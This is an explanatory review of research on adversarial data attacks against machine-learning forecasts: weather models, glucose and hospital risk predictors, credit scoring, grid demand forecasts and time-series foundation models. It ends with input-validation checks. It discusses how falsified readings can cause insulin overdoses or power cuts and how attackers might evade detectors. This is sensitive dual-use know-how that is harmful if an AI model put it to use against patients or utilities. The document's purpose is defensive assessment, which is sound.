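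An AI weather model should be somewhat sensitive to small changes in its input, because the atmosphere is chaotic. If the cyclone would have died at sea had the altered state been real, only the data are wrong, not the AI model. A physics-based model would probably make the same forecast from those data, so comparing the two would not reveal the attack. If the cyclone would have survived, the attack has exploited a flaw in the AI model, and the two forecasts should disagree. Evidence from Ueyama and colleagues suggests that the GenCast attack relies largely on such flaws. Their own method produces more realistic changes, which might be harder to catch by comparing forecasts, but it reduced the forecast rain less.

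The same sensitivity makes it risky to train an AI model to ignore small changes. Mahendran and colleagues warn that the model might also ignore a small but real difference that determines whether a storm forms.

### Chosen perturbations and random noise

Researchers have misled FourCastNet as well as GenCast. FourCastNet makes a single prediction at each step and has no diffusion process for an attacker to approximate. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a white-box method called WAAPO to try to make its 24-hour forecast look like the weather expected after 120 hours. They succeeded when they could change every variable, and got similar results by changing only the temperature near the ground. When they restricted the changes to a patch over South America, the forecast there changed but did not fully match the target, perhaps because the model mixes information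 between regions.

FourCastNet's developers had earlier added random noise to its inputs and found that the average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the original. Arif and colleagues report that their perturbations caused large errors even though they were smaller than this noise, at 56.5% of its overall size for the temperature attack and 10.5% for the local one.

The comparison makes the attack look subtler than it was. The random noise was spread across all 20 variables, while the temperature attack put its whole perturbation into one. By the paper's formula, the attack changed each temperature about 2.5 times as much as the noise did (0.565 × √20). That change is about three quarters of a standard deviation. If FourCastNet scales temperature by roughly 21°C, the global standard deviation in similar data, the typical change would be about 16°C, which a routine check should detect.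 Averaging many noisy forecasts also cancels some of the effects of noise, whereas the attack produced a single forecast. The experiment shows that FourCastNet can be steered, but not that a perturbation smaller than harmless noise is enough to steer it.

Arif and colleagues also consider the attack stealthy because it left wind and pressure unchanged. This might help it pass a check that looks at one variable at a time. But it would make the attack easier to detect with a check that the variables are physically consistent, just as changing one power meter's readings without changing its neighbours' does.

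*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison with random noise. Its method aims to move the forecast at a chosen place to a particular value, such as 9°C to 10°C warmer, without disturbing the forecast elsewhere. It splits the input into broad patterns and fine detail and makes most of its changes in the detail, which helps preserve the normal similarity between neighbouring places and successive days.

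The table gives results for temperature forecasts from an adapted FourCastNet on a coarse global grid. ALA and TAAOWPF are gradient methods originally designed for renewable energy forecasts. All figures are in standardised units, and lower is better for the attacker.

| Method | Error at the target | Unwanted change elsewhere | Average change to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 3.0 | 21.6 | 0.009 |
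| ALA | 0.6 | 14.5 | 0.021 |
| TAAOWPF | 0.7 | 36.6 | 0.021 |
| Best of several random perturbations | 37.6 | 6,237 | 0.171 |

Random noise changed the input about 20 times as much as FABLE did, but it missed the target by much more and disrupted the rest of the forecast. Among the deliberately chosen perturbations, FABLE's were the smallest, averaging about 0.2°C, but ALA's brought the forecast closer to the target. Deng and colleagues write that FABLE consistently caused less disturbance outside the target. Compared with ALA, it did so on their other three datasets but not on this one.

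The test allowed individual values to change by more than the average, up to 2.5 standard deviations, which is more than 50°C for these temperatures. The adapted model forecast one variable at a time from its own past values, so the results may not carry over to a full weather model with dozens of related variables.

Deng and colleagues tested three anomaly detectors, programs that flag unusual inputs, on the same data. The best, Isolation Forest, caught 95% of FABLE's inputs, but only 65% of its alarms were correct. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered inputs, it must have wrongly flagged about half of the unaltered ones. A simpler detector based on principal components caught 7% of the altered inputs, with a false-alarm rate of about 4% by the same calculation. Given these false-alarm rates, neither detector did much better than guessing.

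### Forecasting directly from observations

ECMWF is also developing AI models that skip data assimilation. According to Mahendran and colleagues, this project, AI-DOP, explores whether a model can predict future weather directly from observations, including raw satellite radiation measurements. The model is similar in design to AIFS, but its inputs are instrument readings instead of values on a grid.

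Skipping assimilation would remove one of the main obstacles to the GenCast attack. An attacker with access to the model could calculate how each satellite measurement affects the forecast and alter only those they control. The perturbation budget could then be set for a particular instrument, without estimating one satellite's share of the total error. The attacker might also avoid the comparison with a background forecast, which pulls a false reading back towards the expected value, unless the service kept a similar check.

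Direct forecasting might also help defenders. Mahendran and colleagues note that the contribution of particular observations to a forecast would be easier to measure. If a predicted hurricane depended almost entirely on one satellite, a forecaster could rerun the model without that satellite's data. Mahendran and colleagues also warn that attackers can manipulate explanations of which observations mattered, for example by changing a forecast while keeping its explanation the same. The attacks on GenCast and FourCastNet all altered gridded data, so it is still unknown how easily someone could mislead a model that reads observations directly.

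## How can false vital signs change a patient's predicted risk?

A person with type 1 diabetes usually wears only one glucose sensor, whereas a weather service combines each reading with many others. A false glucose reading can go straight into the prediction that determines the next insulin dose. Hospital monitors and medical records provide more data to cross-check, but people's bodies differ so much that a false value for one patient may look normal for another.

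### From the sensor to the treatment

A continuous glucose monitor takes a reading about every five minutes and sends it over Bluetooth to a phone app. The app passes the reading to a server, where a model combines it with earlier readings, meals and insulin doses to predict the patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The app converts the prediction into a suggested dose, which an insulin pump delivers once the patient approves it. In a hospital, models use heart rate and other vital signs to estimate the risk of sepsis or death, and staff can use the estimates to decide whom to treat first.

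Suppose a patient's true glucose level is a normal 90 mg/dL, but the app receives 220. The false reading may not raise suspicion, because someone with diabetes might well reach that level after a large meal. The app then suggests insulin that the patient does not need, which can lower their glucose dangerously. The danger is greater if their glucose was already low. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) point out in *GlucOS* that insulin can take six hours to act fully and cannot be removed once delivered. An overdose can kill within hours, while a lack of insulin, which a false low reading might cause, takes days to kill.

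### What a false reading does to a glucose forecast

*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) tested this danger on a published prediction model, using about eight weeks of data from each of six patients. The simulated attacker could see the patient's meals and insulin doses on the phone but could change only the sensor's glucose readings. The attack software, URET, tries permitted changes and keeps those that mislead the model most. Each false reading had to lie between the threshold for high glucose (125 mg/dL for a fasting patient, 180 after a meal) and 499 mg/dL, the highest value in the dataset.

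The table gives the share of attacks that made the model predict high glucose, for the least and most affected patients.

| True glucose | Fasting | After a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4–100% | 44.2–97.9% |
| Low | 72.4–100% | 28.0–100% |

These rates mostly measure how much the model relies on its input. A model that predicted normal glucose after a run of readings above 180 would be useless to a patient whose glucose really was that high. The experiment is good evidence that falsified sensor readings can cause a wrong dose, but it does not establish that a better model would resist the attack.

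Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on such a system. They reviewed 20 US-approved medical devices that use machine learning and found that over 80% of the manufacturers either gave no information about their security assessments or used inadequate methods. Manufacturers have trouble testing the whole chain because patients choose their own sensors and phones. One approved insulin app, for example, works with nine models of continuous glucose monitor.

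### Why differences between patients hide attacks

Suppose one patient's glucose averages 100 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 10, and another's averages 150 with a standard deviation of 30. Someone sends a false reading of 190 for each. That reading is nine standard deviations above the first patient's average but only 1.3 above the second's. An alarm set at 180 catches both false readings, but if genuine readings follow a normal distribution, it also goes off for about 16% of the second patient's. Raising the limit to 210 cuts those false alarms to about 2%, but the alarm then misses both false readings.

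Real patients vary in the same way. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) counted statistical outliers in genuine medical data. By one common rule, an average of 12% of each diabetes patient's values were outliers. In a set of intensive-care records, the average was 5%, but one patient reached 37%. An anomaly detector trained on all patients may accept almost anything as normal, while one trained only on patients with stable readings may flag other patients' genuine readings.

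### Training detectors on the less vulnerable patients

In an earlier paper, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, had proposed choosing the training patients by how strongly an attack affects them. They gave each attacked reading a risk score:

R = S × (y − y′)²

Here y is the glucose prediction from the true data and y′ the prediction from the altered data. The weight S reflects the medical danger of the change. It is 64 if low glucose appears high, 32 if normal glucose appears high, and 2 if normal glucose appears low. Raising a prediction from 90 to 210 therefore scores 32 × 120², or 460,800. The researchers chose the weights themselves because they had no access to specialists.

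They then grouped 12 patients by how their scores developed over time. The attack had less effect on three patients, whose genuine readings tended to fall in the normal range more often. Training the detectors on those three patients alone raised recall, the share of false readings that a detector catches, by 27.5% for one detector and 16.8% for another, while a third detector already caught every false reading.

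ROAST extends the idea to three tasks and also trains the detector on altered readings from the less vulnerable patients, as examples of attacks.

| Task | Less vulnerable patients | Altered vital sign | Permitted false values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose prediction | 3 of 12 | Glucose | 125–499 or 180–499 mg/dL |
| Death in intensive care | 889 of 13,000 | Pacemaker rate | 150–200 beats a minute |
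| Sepsis | 11,299 of 40,336 | Heart rate | 120–140 beats a minute |

Of the four attacks, URET is black-box, while FGSM, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack are white-box. Of the five detectors, kNN measures how far a reading lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data. One-Class SVM and Deep SVDD draw a boundary around normal data, and Deep SVDD uses a neural network to do this. MAD-GAN and an LSTM autoencoder learn to reproduce normal sequences and flag any sequence they reproduce badly. The main results cover URET and FGSM against kNN, One-Class SVM and MAD-GAN.

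ROAST also changed the risk score, which now squares the change in the reading instead of the change in the prediction and multiplies the result by a weight for that vital sign. Each experiment altered only one vital sign, so the weight was the same for every patient and could not affect the grouping. A "less vulnerable" patient is therefore one whose readings the attack changed less, which is a doubtful measure of danger. FGSM changes every reading by the same amount, so under that attack the patients' scores should hardly differ unless the limits on plausible values restricted some of the changes.

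### How large were the gains?

ROAST raised recall by an average of 16.2% against URET and 3.93% against FGSM, compared with training on genuine data from all patients. These gains are relative, so a detector that caught half of the false readings would catch 58% after a gain of 16.2%.

The higher figure, 16.2%, comes largely from one result, an 89.8% rise in recall for One-Class SVM on the mortality data. If 16.2% is a plain average of the nine combinations of dataset and detector, the other eight gained only about 7% on average. The false values in the mortality test were also unusually easy to catch by other means. The false pacemaker rates had to be at least 150 beats a minute, but the highest genuine rate in the data was 130, so a rule rejecting anything above 130 would have caught them all without a false alarm.

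In absolute terms, recall for the more vulnerable patients rose by only six percentage points, from 0.65 to 0.71, averaged over all datasets, attacks and detectors. It was 0.72 for the less vulnerable patients, so the detectors protected the majority of patients, who were left out of the training data, about as well as the rest. But the detectors still missed nearly three in ten false readings. Against PGD, their average recall was 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 of detectors trained on genuine and altered data from all patients.

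Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Under FGSM, it changed as follows.

| Detector | Trained on all patients | ROAST |
|---|---|---|
| kNN | 0.6005 | 0.3932 |
| One-Class SVM | 0.5365 | 0.5392 |
| MAD-GAN | 0.9996 | 0.9996 |

Elnawawy and colleagues describe precision as largely preserved, which is true of two of the three detectors. With the third, kNN, six in ten alarms were false after the change.

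The comparison also started from poor detectors. All except MAD-GAN used a setting that treats about half of the training data as abnormal. The researchers kept this setting fixed to isolate the effect of the training data. It suits ROAST, whose training data were half altered, but the comparison detectors had learned only from genuine data, so they would flag about half of ordinary readings, or roughly 144 a day from a glucose sensor. A detector that flagged half of all readings at random would have a recall of 0.5, so the starting recall of 0.65 was only modestly better than chance.

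The most important limit of ROAST's results is that they come from a simulated attacker who does not know about the detector and does not try to evade it. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could accept a smaller effect on the prediction to reduce the chance of detection. Neural detectors may be especially vulnerable, because an attacker with a copy of one can compute its gradients.

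### Changing the medical record instead of the sensor

Hospitals also predict risk from diagnoses and prescriptions, which they store as standard codes. In *SurvAttack*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) attacked survival models, which estimate the time until an event. They used patient records from a university medical centre, and the event was acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

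The attack can remove a code, add a related one or replace one with the other. It looks for related codes in the official classifications, where similar diseases or drugs share a branch, and keeps those that often occur together in real records. This stops it from giving a patient with type 1 diabetes a second diagnosis of type 2. It then ranks the possible changes by

score = ΔF × e^(λs)

where ΔF is the change in the predicted time, s measures how similar the altered record is to the original, and λ sets how much similarity counts. The attack makes the highest-scoring changes first and stops when it reaches its goal or the similarity falls below 0.90. It needs only the model's output and took about 18 seconds per patient.

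The table shows the c-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order. Random ranking scores 0.5.

| Model | Unaltered records | Random changes | SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.084 |
| DeepSurv | 0.693 | 0.564 | 0.057 |
| N-MTLR | 0.624 | 0.475 | 0.059 |
| DeepHit | 0.653 | 0.332 | 0.069 |

A score near zero means that the attack almost completely reversed the ranking, putting the patients in least danger first. Changing the data of only the 565 patients who developed kidney injury, out of 3,549 in the test set, reduced DeepSurv's score to 0.089. The changes in the "random" column were not fully random, since changes unrelated to the outcome should not push a score far below 0.5.

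A real attacker would find this hard to repeat because the method sorts patients by when their kidney injury occurred, which nobody knows in advance. A doctor's early judgement might be a rough substitute, but the attacker would also need permission to edit hundreds of records. Moving a single patient up or down the list requires much less, and the experiment suggests that the models do little to prevent it.

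The altered records probably would not look normal to a doctor. A neural network, not a clinician, assessed the similarity, and the attack most often added the code for a heart attack. Software might accept that code in a patient with related heart disease, but a doctor who knew the patient would probably notice it.

### A detector for one patient

If differences between patients are the problem, a detector can learn what is normal for one person. *Patient-Specific Spatio-Temporal False Data Injection Attack Detection for IoMT* (Alkhammash, Ghaleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin of a single monitored subject, built from eight kinds of measurement, including heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. The twin is a neural network that predicts the next set of readings from the last ten.

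A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity, then combines the prediction with the actual reading, weighting each by its accuracy, as data assimilation does in weather forecasting. The gap between the two, called the innovation, serves the same purpose as the residual in a power grid, except that the expected value is based on the patient's habits instead of the laws of circuits.

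The detector summarises 30 consecutive innovations in 18 numbers, which describe their size, trend and sudden jumps, and whether related vital signs still move together. A small neural network trained on labelled attacks then classifies the readings as genuine or false.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Genuine windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin and trained classifier | 97.3% | 91.4% | 3.6% |
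| Same classifier on raw readings | 46.4% | 66.5% | 9.3% |
| Twin and Isolation Forest | 81.2% | 47.9% | 35.1% |
| Twin and simple threshold | 98.1% | 28.2% | 99.5% |

The twin helped a great deal, but only with a classifier trained on the same types of attack. It was also a surprisingly weak forecaster, with an average error only 7.4% smaller than that of a rule that assumes each reading will equal the last. Alkhammash and colleagues did not try that rule in the detector, so a much simpler program might have done nearly as well.

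It is also unclear what data the twin receives during an attack. In one passage, it uses only clean past data, and in another, it predicts from the readings as they arrive. The high recall fits the first description better, because a twin that predicted from falsified readings would soon treat a constant shift as normal, but a real monitor under attack has no clean copy of the readings.

### When the attacker has a copy of the twin

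In one of the five types of attack, the attacker has the trained twin and gradually replaces the true reading with the twin's prediction plus an offset of 1.5 standard deviations. Alkhammash and colleagues report that detectors using the twin "consistently detected" this attack.

The test is weaker than it sounds because an offset of 1.5 standard deviations is about 40 times the twin's average error, so it leaves a large and steady innovation. A more careful attacker would use the copy to find an offset small enough to pass. The classifier had also trained on five examples of this attack, and the evaluation contained only three more. The researchers did not test attacks computed against the classifier itself, and they acknowledge that someone with full access to the twin could in theory escape detection. They consider that level of access unrealistic for an attacker in practice.

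### Limiting the dose instead of finding the attack

Venugopalan and colleagues took a different approach with GlucOS, a system that delivers insulin automatically. It limits how much insulin a prediction can trigger, rather than trying to decide whether the prediction can be trusted.

GlucOS runs two programs that each calculate an insulin dose every five minutes. One is a predictive model that anticipates meals, and the other is a simple safe model that uses only the current glucose level and the insulin already in the body. Food determines how much insulin the patient needs, so any two correct methods must deliver about the same total over a long enough period and should differ only in timing. GlucOS therefore adds up the difference between the two models' doses over the past three hours and lets the predictive model exceed the safe one by no more than three hours' worth of background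 insulin, the amount the body needs even without food. For a patient who needs one unit an hour, a wrong prediction could add at most three units. The body's own glucose production would use up that excess over the next three hours, although glucose might still fall too low in the meantime.

The researchers tested the limit on 21 simulated patients with a malicious model that ordered ten times the correct dose. Without the limit, the patients spent no time in the healthy glucose range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, and their glucose fell so low that it would probably have killed them. With the limit, they spent 78.22% of the time in range, compared with 88.44% under correct dosing. The limit did little harm when the model was not malicious. Average time in range was then 86.84% with the limit, compared with 82.48% with the safe model alone.

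One person has also used the full system to manage diabetes. During a week with the predictive model, GlucOS used that model's output for 39.9% of its commands and the safe model's for 27.1%, and the two models agreed on the rest. The limit therefore affected more than a quarter of commands, even without an attack.

This protection works against a malicious or badly mistaken model, including one unlike any known attack. But GlucOS assumes that the glucose sensor is accurate. If the sensor reports 220 when the true level is 90, both models call for insulin, and limiting the difference between them does not help. A second safeguard stops delivery when glucose falls much faster than the insulin should make it fall. A sensor that kept reporting high values would not trigger this safeguard, because the insulin would seem not to be working. GlucOS also warns users when it predicts low glucose,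 and six students who tried the warnings for two months cut their time below 70 mg/dL from 2.7% to 1.6%. Those warnings rely on the same sensor, so a false high reading would prevent them too. A finger-prick test would reveal the error, because the attacker that Elnawawy and colleagues simulated could not alter those readings, but the patient would need a reason to take one.

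## How does a distorted estimate become a wrong decision or a false scenario?

A false glucose reading is dangerous because an app uses it to calculate an insulin dose. The damage from a false estimate depends on whether it crosses a decision threshold, what other figures it is added to, and whether it is later reused as an input.

### One hundred bad loans

Suppose 100 people each apply to a lender for a loan of 10,000. Each has a true default risk of 20%, and the lender loses 4,500, or 45% of the loan, on each default. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 10%, but false data lower every estimate to 4%, so it approves all 100.

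A cut-off of 10% makes sense if each repaid loan earns 500. With a default risk of p, the average profit on a loan is then

500(1 − p) − 4,500p = 5,000(0.10 − p)

which is zero at 10%. The lender's estimates predict a profit of 30,000 on the 100 loans, but the true risk implies a loss of 50,000.

A large loss requires an estimate below the cut-off and a true risk well above it. If the false data had lowered the estimates only to 11%, the lender would have refused everyone and lost nothing, although each estimate would still have been nine percentage points too low. For an applicant with a true risk of 10.5%, a one-point error would be enough to get a loan approved, but that loan would lose only 25 on average.

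Lenders also combine the estimates to decide how much money to hold against losses. The expected loss is the average loss, which for each loan is the default risk multiplied by the amount lent and the share lost on default. The 95% value at risk is the smallest amount that losses have at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The table shows all three for the 100 loans, assuming that borrowers default independently.

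| Measure | At the estimated risk of 4% | At the true risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 18,000 | 90,000 |
| Value at risk (95%) | 31,500 | 121,500 |
| Expected shortfall (95%) | 38,400 | 128,500 |

The lender believes that losses have less than a 5% chance of exceeding 31,500, but they are almost certain to do so.

Because ordinary errors partly cancel, they distort a total much less than errors that all go in the same direction. If each estimate were wrong by five percentage points in a random direction, the expected loss would typically be wrong by about 2,250, compared with 22,500 if every error had the same sign.

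### How an attack changed the figures for a loan portfolio

In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Samruddhi Baviskar measured these quantities for a neural network that scores borrowers. The attacks could change each field by up to 0.05 standard deviations. PGD reduced the network's ROC AUC from 0.735 to 0.658 and changed the portfolio figures as follows.

| Measure | Unaltered data | PGD | Change |
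|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 15,071 | 15,841 | +5.1% |
| Value at risk (95%) | 37,376 | 38,141 | +2.0% |
| Expected shortfall (95%) | 53,814 | 54,192 | +0.7% |

The portfolio figures rose, whereas the false data in the example above made the loans look safer. The attack was untargeted, so it tried to make good borrowers look risky as well as bad borrowers look safe. If the portfolio figures use the model's own default probabilities, as the paper's formula suggests, the total probably rose because there were more good borrowers, and the increases in their risk scores outweighed the decreases for bad borrowers. Baviskar also reports that the model missed more of the high-risk accounts, which a modest rise in the total would hide. Fraudsters would push every risk score down, so the 5.1% rise does not estimate what they would cost a lender.

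The altered records were not necessarily feasible. The method can keep each field within its valid range and lock fields that an applicant cannot change, but it does not enforce rules that link fields. The results are also hard to check because Baviskar does not name the dataset.

### When a demand forecast is too low

Grid operators decide a day ahead which generators to run, because many cannot start at short notice. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) studied how false temperature forecasts would affect that decision. Utilities often get their temperature forecasts from outside services, and these forecasts may be easier to tamper with than the utilities' own data.

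Researchers trained three neural networks to forecast electricity demand in Switzerland. They then altered the temperature inputs by up to 4°F (2.2°C), without using the networks' parameters. In one attack, they trained a substitute model on the same data, and in the other, they estimated gradients by querying the real model. The average forecast error rose from 1.5–1.7% to 9–13%.

Next, Chen and colleagues used the false forecasts to schedule seven simulated generators. Demand was typically 6,500 to 9,500 MW, and lowering the temperature-based forecasts by more than 1,000 MW left too few generators running. In a 70-day test, the operator had to cut off some customers on 19 days under the substitute-model attack and on 22 days under the query attack. On at least 60 days, the generators could not change their output fast enough to follow demand. The paper gives no matching figures for unaltered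 forecasts, so some of those days may have had the same problems without an attack.

The simulated operator kept a reserve of 3% of forecast demand, or 240 MW for a forecast of 8,000 MW. That would cover a forecast 200 MW too low, but not one 1,000 MW too low. In one case, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500 MW generator switched off. Forecasts that were too high did less harm because the operator could still meet demand, though it paid for generators it did not need. On some days, this added four to five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000.

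Chen and colleagues left the limits of transmission lines out of their model, and they expect worse results with those limits included. But a real operator could import power or revise the forecast during the day, so the number of days with power cuts is only a rough guide.

### How 22 kilowatts can stop a restoration

A much smaller error can matter when a grid has little spare capacity. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) simulated the recovery of a local network after a blackout. The network was split into four microgrids, and a planning program used demand forecasts to decide which customers to reconnect at each stage.

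In one test, the attack altered eight weather values in the forecasting model's input. In the worst-affected microgrid, actual demand exceeded the forecast by 21 kW in the first stage and 22 kW in the second. The first gap caused no trouble, but the second, less than 1% of the microgrid's demand, made the plan fail. Chao and colleagues attribute this to the inverters that balance supply and demand. In the first stage, the inverters could use their full capacity, but in later stages the model limited how quickly they could change output.

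Altering four values made the same stage fail, leaving 81% of the microgrid's demand without power. Another microgrid recovered fully despite the attack. The simulation fixed the output of most power sources in advance, but an operator who noticed a shortfall of under 1% might be able to adjust them. The 81% figure is therefore better evidence of how brittle a fixed plan can be than of how long customers would wait for power.

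### False solar, wind and demand forecasts together

Conventional power stations have to meet whatever demand is left after solar and wind. If an attacker lowers the demand forecast by 500 MW and raises the solar forecast by 500 MW, the operator schedules 1,000 MW too little. Each error might fall within the normal range for its own forecast.

*Impact of Solar Integration on Grid Security* (2025) measured part of this effect in a simulated grid. False solar data alone raised operating costs by $3,250 an hour, or about 2.4%, and forced the operator to cut off 34 MW of demand. The damage was much greater when the attacker also falsified demand data.

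Such experiments often give the attacker generous access. Imgrund and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on weather forecasts for renewable energy assumed the attacker could directly change either the forecasts or the records of past power generation.

### New forecasting models

Time-series foundation models learn from many kinds of data and can forecast a new series without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of these models. A white-box attack on Google's TimesFM raised its error by 27 times the normal level on electricity data and 49 times on solar data, while a black-box attack raised it by only 1.5 and 3 times. On the same two datasets, the white-box attack raised the error of the other three models it was used on by about the normal level or less.

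Zhang and colleagues describe the perturbations as minimal, but they averaged their results over size limits ranging from 25% to 100% of the input's variance. On standardised data, the upper limit would allow a change of one standard deviation at each altered time step, which an operator might well notice.

Shi, Sun and colleagues made even larger changes in *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026), where they attacked TimesFM and another large model, TimeLLM. They measured how far the altered readings were from the true ones, on a scale where replacing every reading with the series average would score 1. The milder of their two attacks scored about 2.4 and 2.5 on two of the datasets, so the altered readings were less accurate than the average alone would have been. Shi and colleagues explain how a false demand forecast could lead to a wrong bid in an electricity market, but measure only the forecasts.

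Two other studies tested faults and noise instead of attacks. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated faulty sensors and found that three foundation models had the largest errors of the 21 forecasting methods tested. Two older neural networks, LSTM and GRU, were hardly affected. Some of the faults must have been extreme, because a method that repeats the last reading also did very badly. The paper's summary says that the foundation models were the most accurate on clean data, but its results rank TimesFM second, Chronos 11th and Moirai 13th.

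*Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) found that a newer model, Chronos-2, forecast demand more accurately than the other models when given accurate forecasts of related conditions. Its advantage shrank as those forecasts became noisier, and an older model, TimesNet, handled severe noise better. A utility that picks the most accurate model may therefore be picking one that relies more on outside data.

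### Why a larger forecast error can do less harm

Suppose a factory can run in either of two hours, and electricity costs 40 in the first and 80 in the second. If a false forecast puts both prices 50 too high, the factory still runs in the cheaper hour. If the forecast swaps the prices, each is wrong by only 40, but the factory runs in the more expensive hour and pays twice as much.

In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) found the same pattern in simulations of factories that shift production to cheaper hours. A neural network predicted German electricity prices from the previous day's prices and from forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. One attack was designed to make the price forecast as wrong as possible. The other, the mirror attack, was designed to invert the day's price pattern, so that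 expensive hours looked cheap.

The mirror attack caused only a third to a half as much forecast error as the other attack but did more financial damage. At the largest allowed perturbation, half a standard deviation, it wiped out the most flexible factory's savings, which had been 8.3% of its electricity bill. The other attack left all the simulated factories with more than 70% of their savings.

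The factories kept about 90% of their savings when the changes were no larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. Kortmann and Cramer chose that limit by looking at plots and judging when the changes became easy to see. A stronger attack might do more damage within the same limit, because the mirror attack pushes the forecast toward a harmful price pattern without calculating which forecast would produce the most expensive schedule. The attack was less able to reverse the daily price pattern in summer, when solar power makes that pattern very strong.

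Tests that report only forecast error, as those on foundation models do, can therefore rank attacks in the wrong order of danger.

### Many scenarios, one false starting point

A planner may run a model many times to see the range of possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's electricity demand will be 9,000 MW, but false data lower every forecast by 1,000 MW. The planner runs 50 scenarios with small random differences, and they cluster around 8,000 MW with a standard deviation of 100 MW. Most fall between 7,800 and 8,200 MW, which makes the forecast look reliable, but actual demand is ten standard deviations above their average.

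Increasing the number of scenarios from 50 to 500 reduces the standard error of their average from about 14 MW to about 4.5 MW, but the average remains 1,000 MW too low. The spread of the scenarios reflects only the uncertainty that the planner built into them. It would reveal the false data only if some of the runs used different data.

A distorted estimate can also make a stress test wrong. If the lender tests its 100 loans against a recession that doubles the default risk, it raises its estimate from 4% to 8% and calculates an expected loss of 36,000. That is less than half of the 90,000 it should expect even without a recession.

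A digital twin has the same weakness, because its scenarios start from live data. In *The Dark Side of Digital Twins*, Homaei, González Morales and colleagues (2025) attacked the water-demand forecasts of a twin built for a Spanish supply network. They altered past consumption and temperature data by up to 1% of each variable's range. The table gives the average percentage error for two versions of the forecasting model.

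| Model | Unaltered data | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 24.4% | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| LSTM+ | 25.0% | 35.6% | 35.7% |

The paper's summary gives 26% as the starting error, but that figure matches LSTM+'s error under a very small attack, not on unaltered data. The attack's formula also uses the true future consumption, which a real attacker would have to estimate. Homaei and colleagues did not test whether the false forecasts would cause wrong decisions about pumping or storage. Since the forecasts were already wrong by about a quarter on average, a careful operator would probably keep enough water in reserve to absorb some of the extra error.

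### Errors that return as inputs

Some demand models forecast one hour at a time and use each forecast as an input to the next. If 80% of an error carries over to the next forecast, a single error of 100 MW shrinks to 80 MW after an hour and 64 MW after two. If an attacker adds another 100 MW every hour, the total error approaches 500 MW. New meter readings would correct this, unless the attacker can falsify them too.

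False data can also affect how a detector evaluates later data. Shi and colleagues' detector adds each batch of readings it accepts to the context it uses to evaluate later batches, so a false batch that gets through could make the next false batch look more normal.

In lending, falsified data may cause further errors when the lender retrains its model. Suppose the 100 dishonest applicants copied the profile of 900 honest borrowers whose true risk is 4%. On average, 36 honest borrowers and 20 dishonest ones default, so the new model would estimate the risk for that profile at 5.6%. Honest applicants might then have to pay more interest. If more than 37.5% of the people with that profile had falsified their data, the estimate would rise above 10% and the lender would refuse everyone with that profile.

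### Hiding a risk or inventing one

On a power grid, hiding a risk is usually more dangerous than inventing one. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) describes both possibilities for a transmission line. If false data make the line's capacity look smaller, the operator uses more expensive generators to avoid congestion that does not exist, and prices rise. If false data make the load on the line look smaller, the operator may send too much power through it, which can damage equipment and, in severe conditions, start a chain of failures.

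Hiding a risk also removes the warning that would prompt someone to check, as with the concealed storms described earlier. Within days, forecasters see that an invented storm has not arrived.

Repeated false alarms can cause serious harm because people may stop responding. Suppose each response costs 1 million and a response to a real emergency prevents 4 million in damage. Responding is worthwhile only if more than 25% of alarms are real. If a system normally gives 10 real alarms a year and an attacker adds 40 false ones, only 20% are real. An operator who cannot tell real alarms from false ones would save money by ignoring them all, so the attacker would no longer need to hide the next emergency.

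In lending, an invented risk can stay hidden longer than a concealed one. A bad borrower who gets a loan eventually defaults, and the lender can investigate. If false data make a good borrower look risky, the lender refuses the loan and never learns whether that person would have repaid. Retraining the model on past loans would not correct the mistake, because the refused applicant has no loan in the data.

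## Which checks can a decision-support system run, and what should it do when one fails?

The best time to catch false data is before anyone acts on the estimate. The checks below are ordered roughly by how much computing they need, from simple rules on single values, which need almost none, to checks on the final estimate, which can require running the model many times.

### Format, range and cross-field rules

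The simplest rules reject values that no real record could contain, such as a negative loan amount. NOAA's *MADIS Meteorological Surface Quality Control Checks* lists the limits that the US weather and ocean agency applies to readings from ground stations. The table shows some of them, along with limits on how fast a reading may change.

| Measurement | Permitted range | Largest change per hour |
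|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | −60 to 130°F (−51 to 54°C) | 35°F (19°C) |
| Sea-level pressure | 846 to 1,100 millibars | 15 millibars |
| Wind speed | 0 to 250 knots | 20 knots |
| Accumulated rain or snow | 0 to 44 inches | – |

Rules that link fields catch some values that look normal on their own. The dewpoint, the temperature at which moisture starts to condense, cannot be higher than the air temperature. If a station reports a higher dewpoint, NOAA flags both readings, because it is unclear from the rule alone which one is wrong. Lenders can use the instalment formula to check loan fields against each other in the same way.

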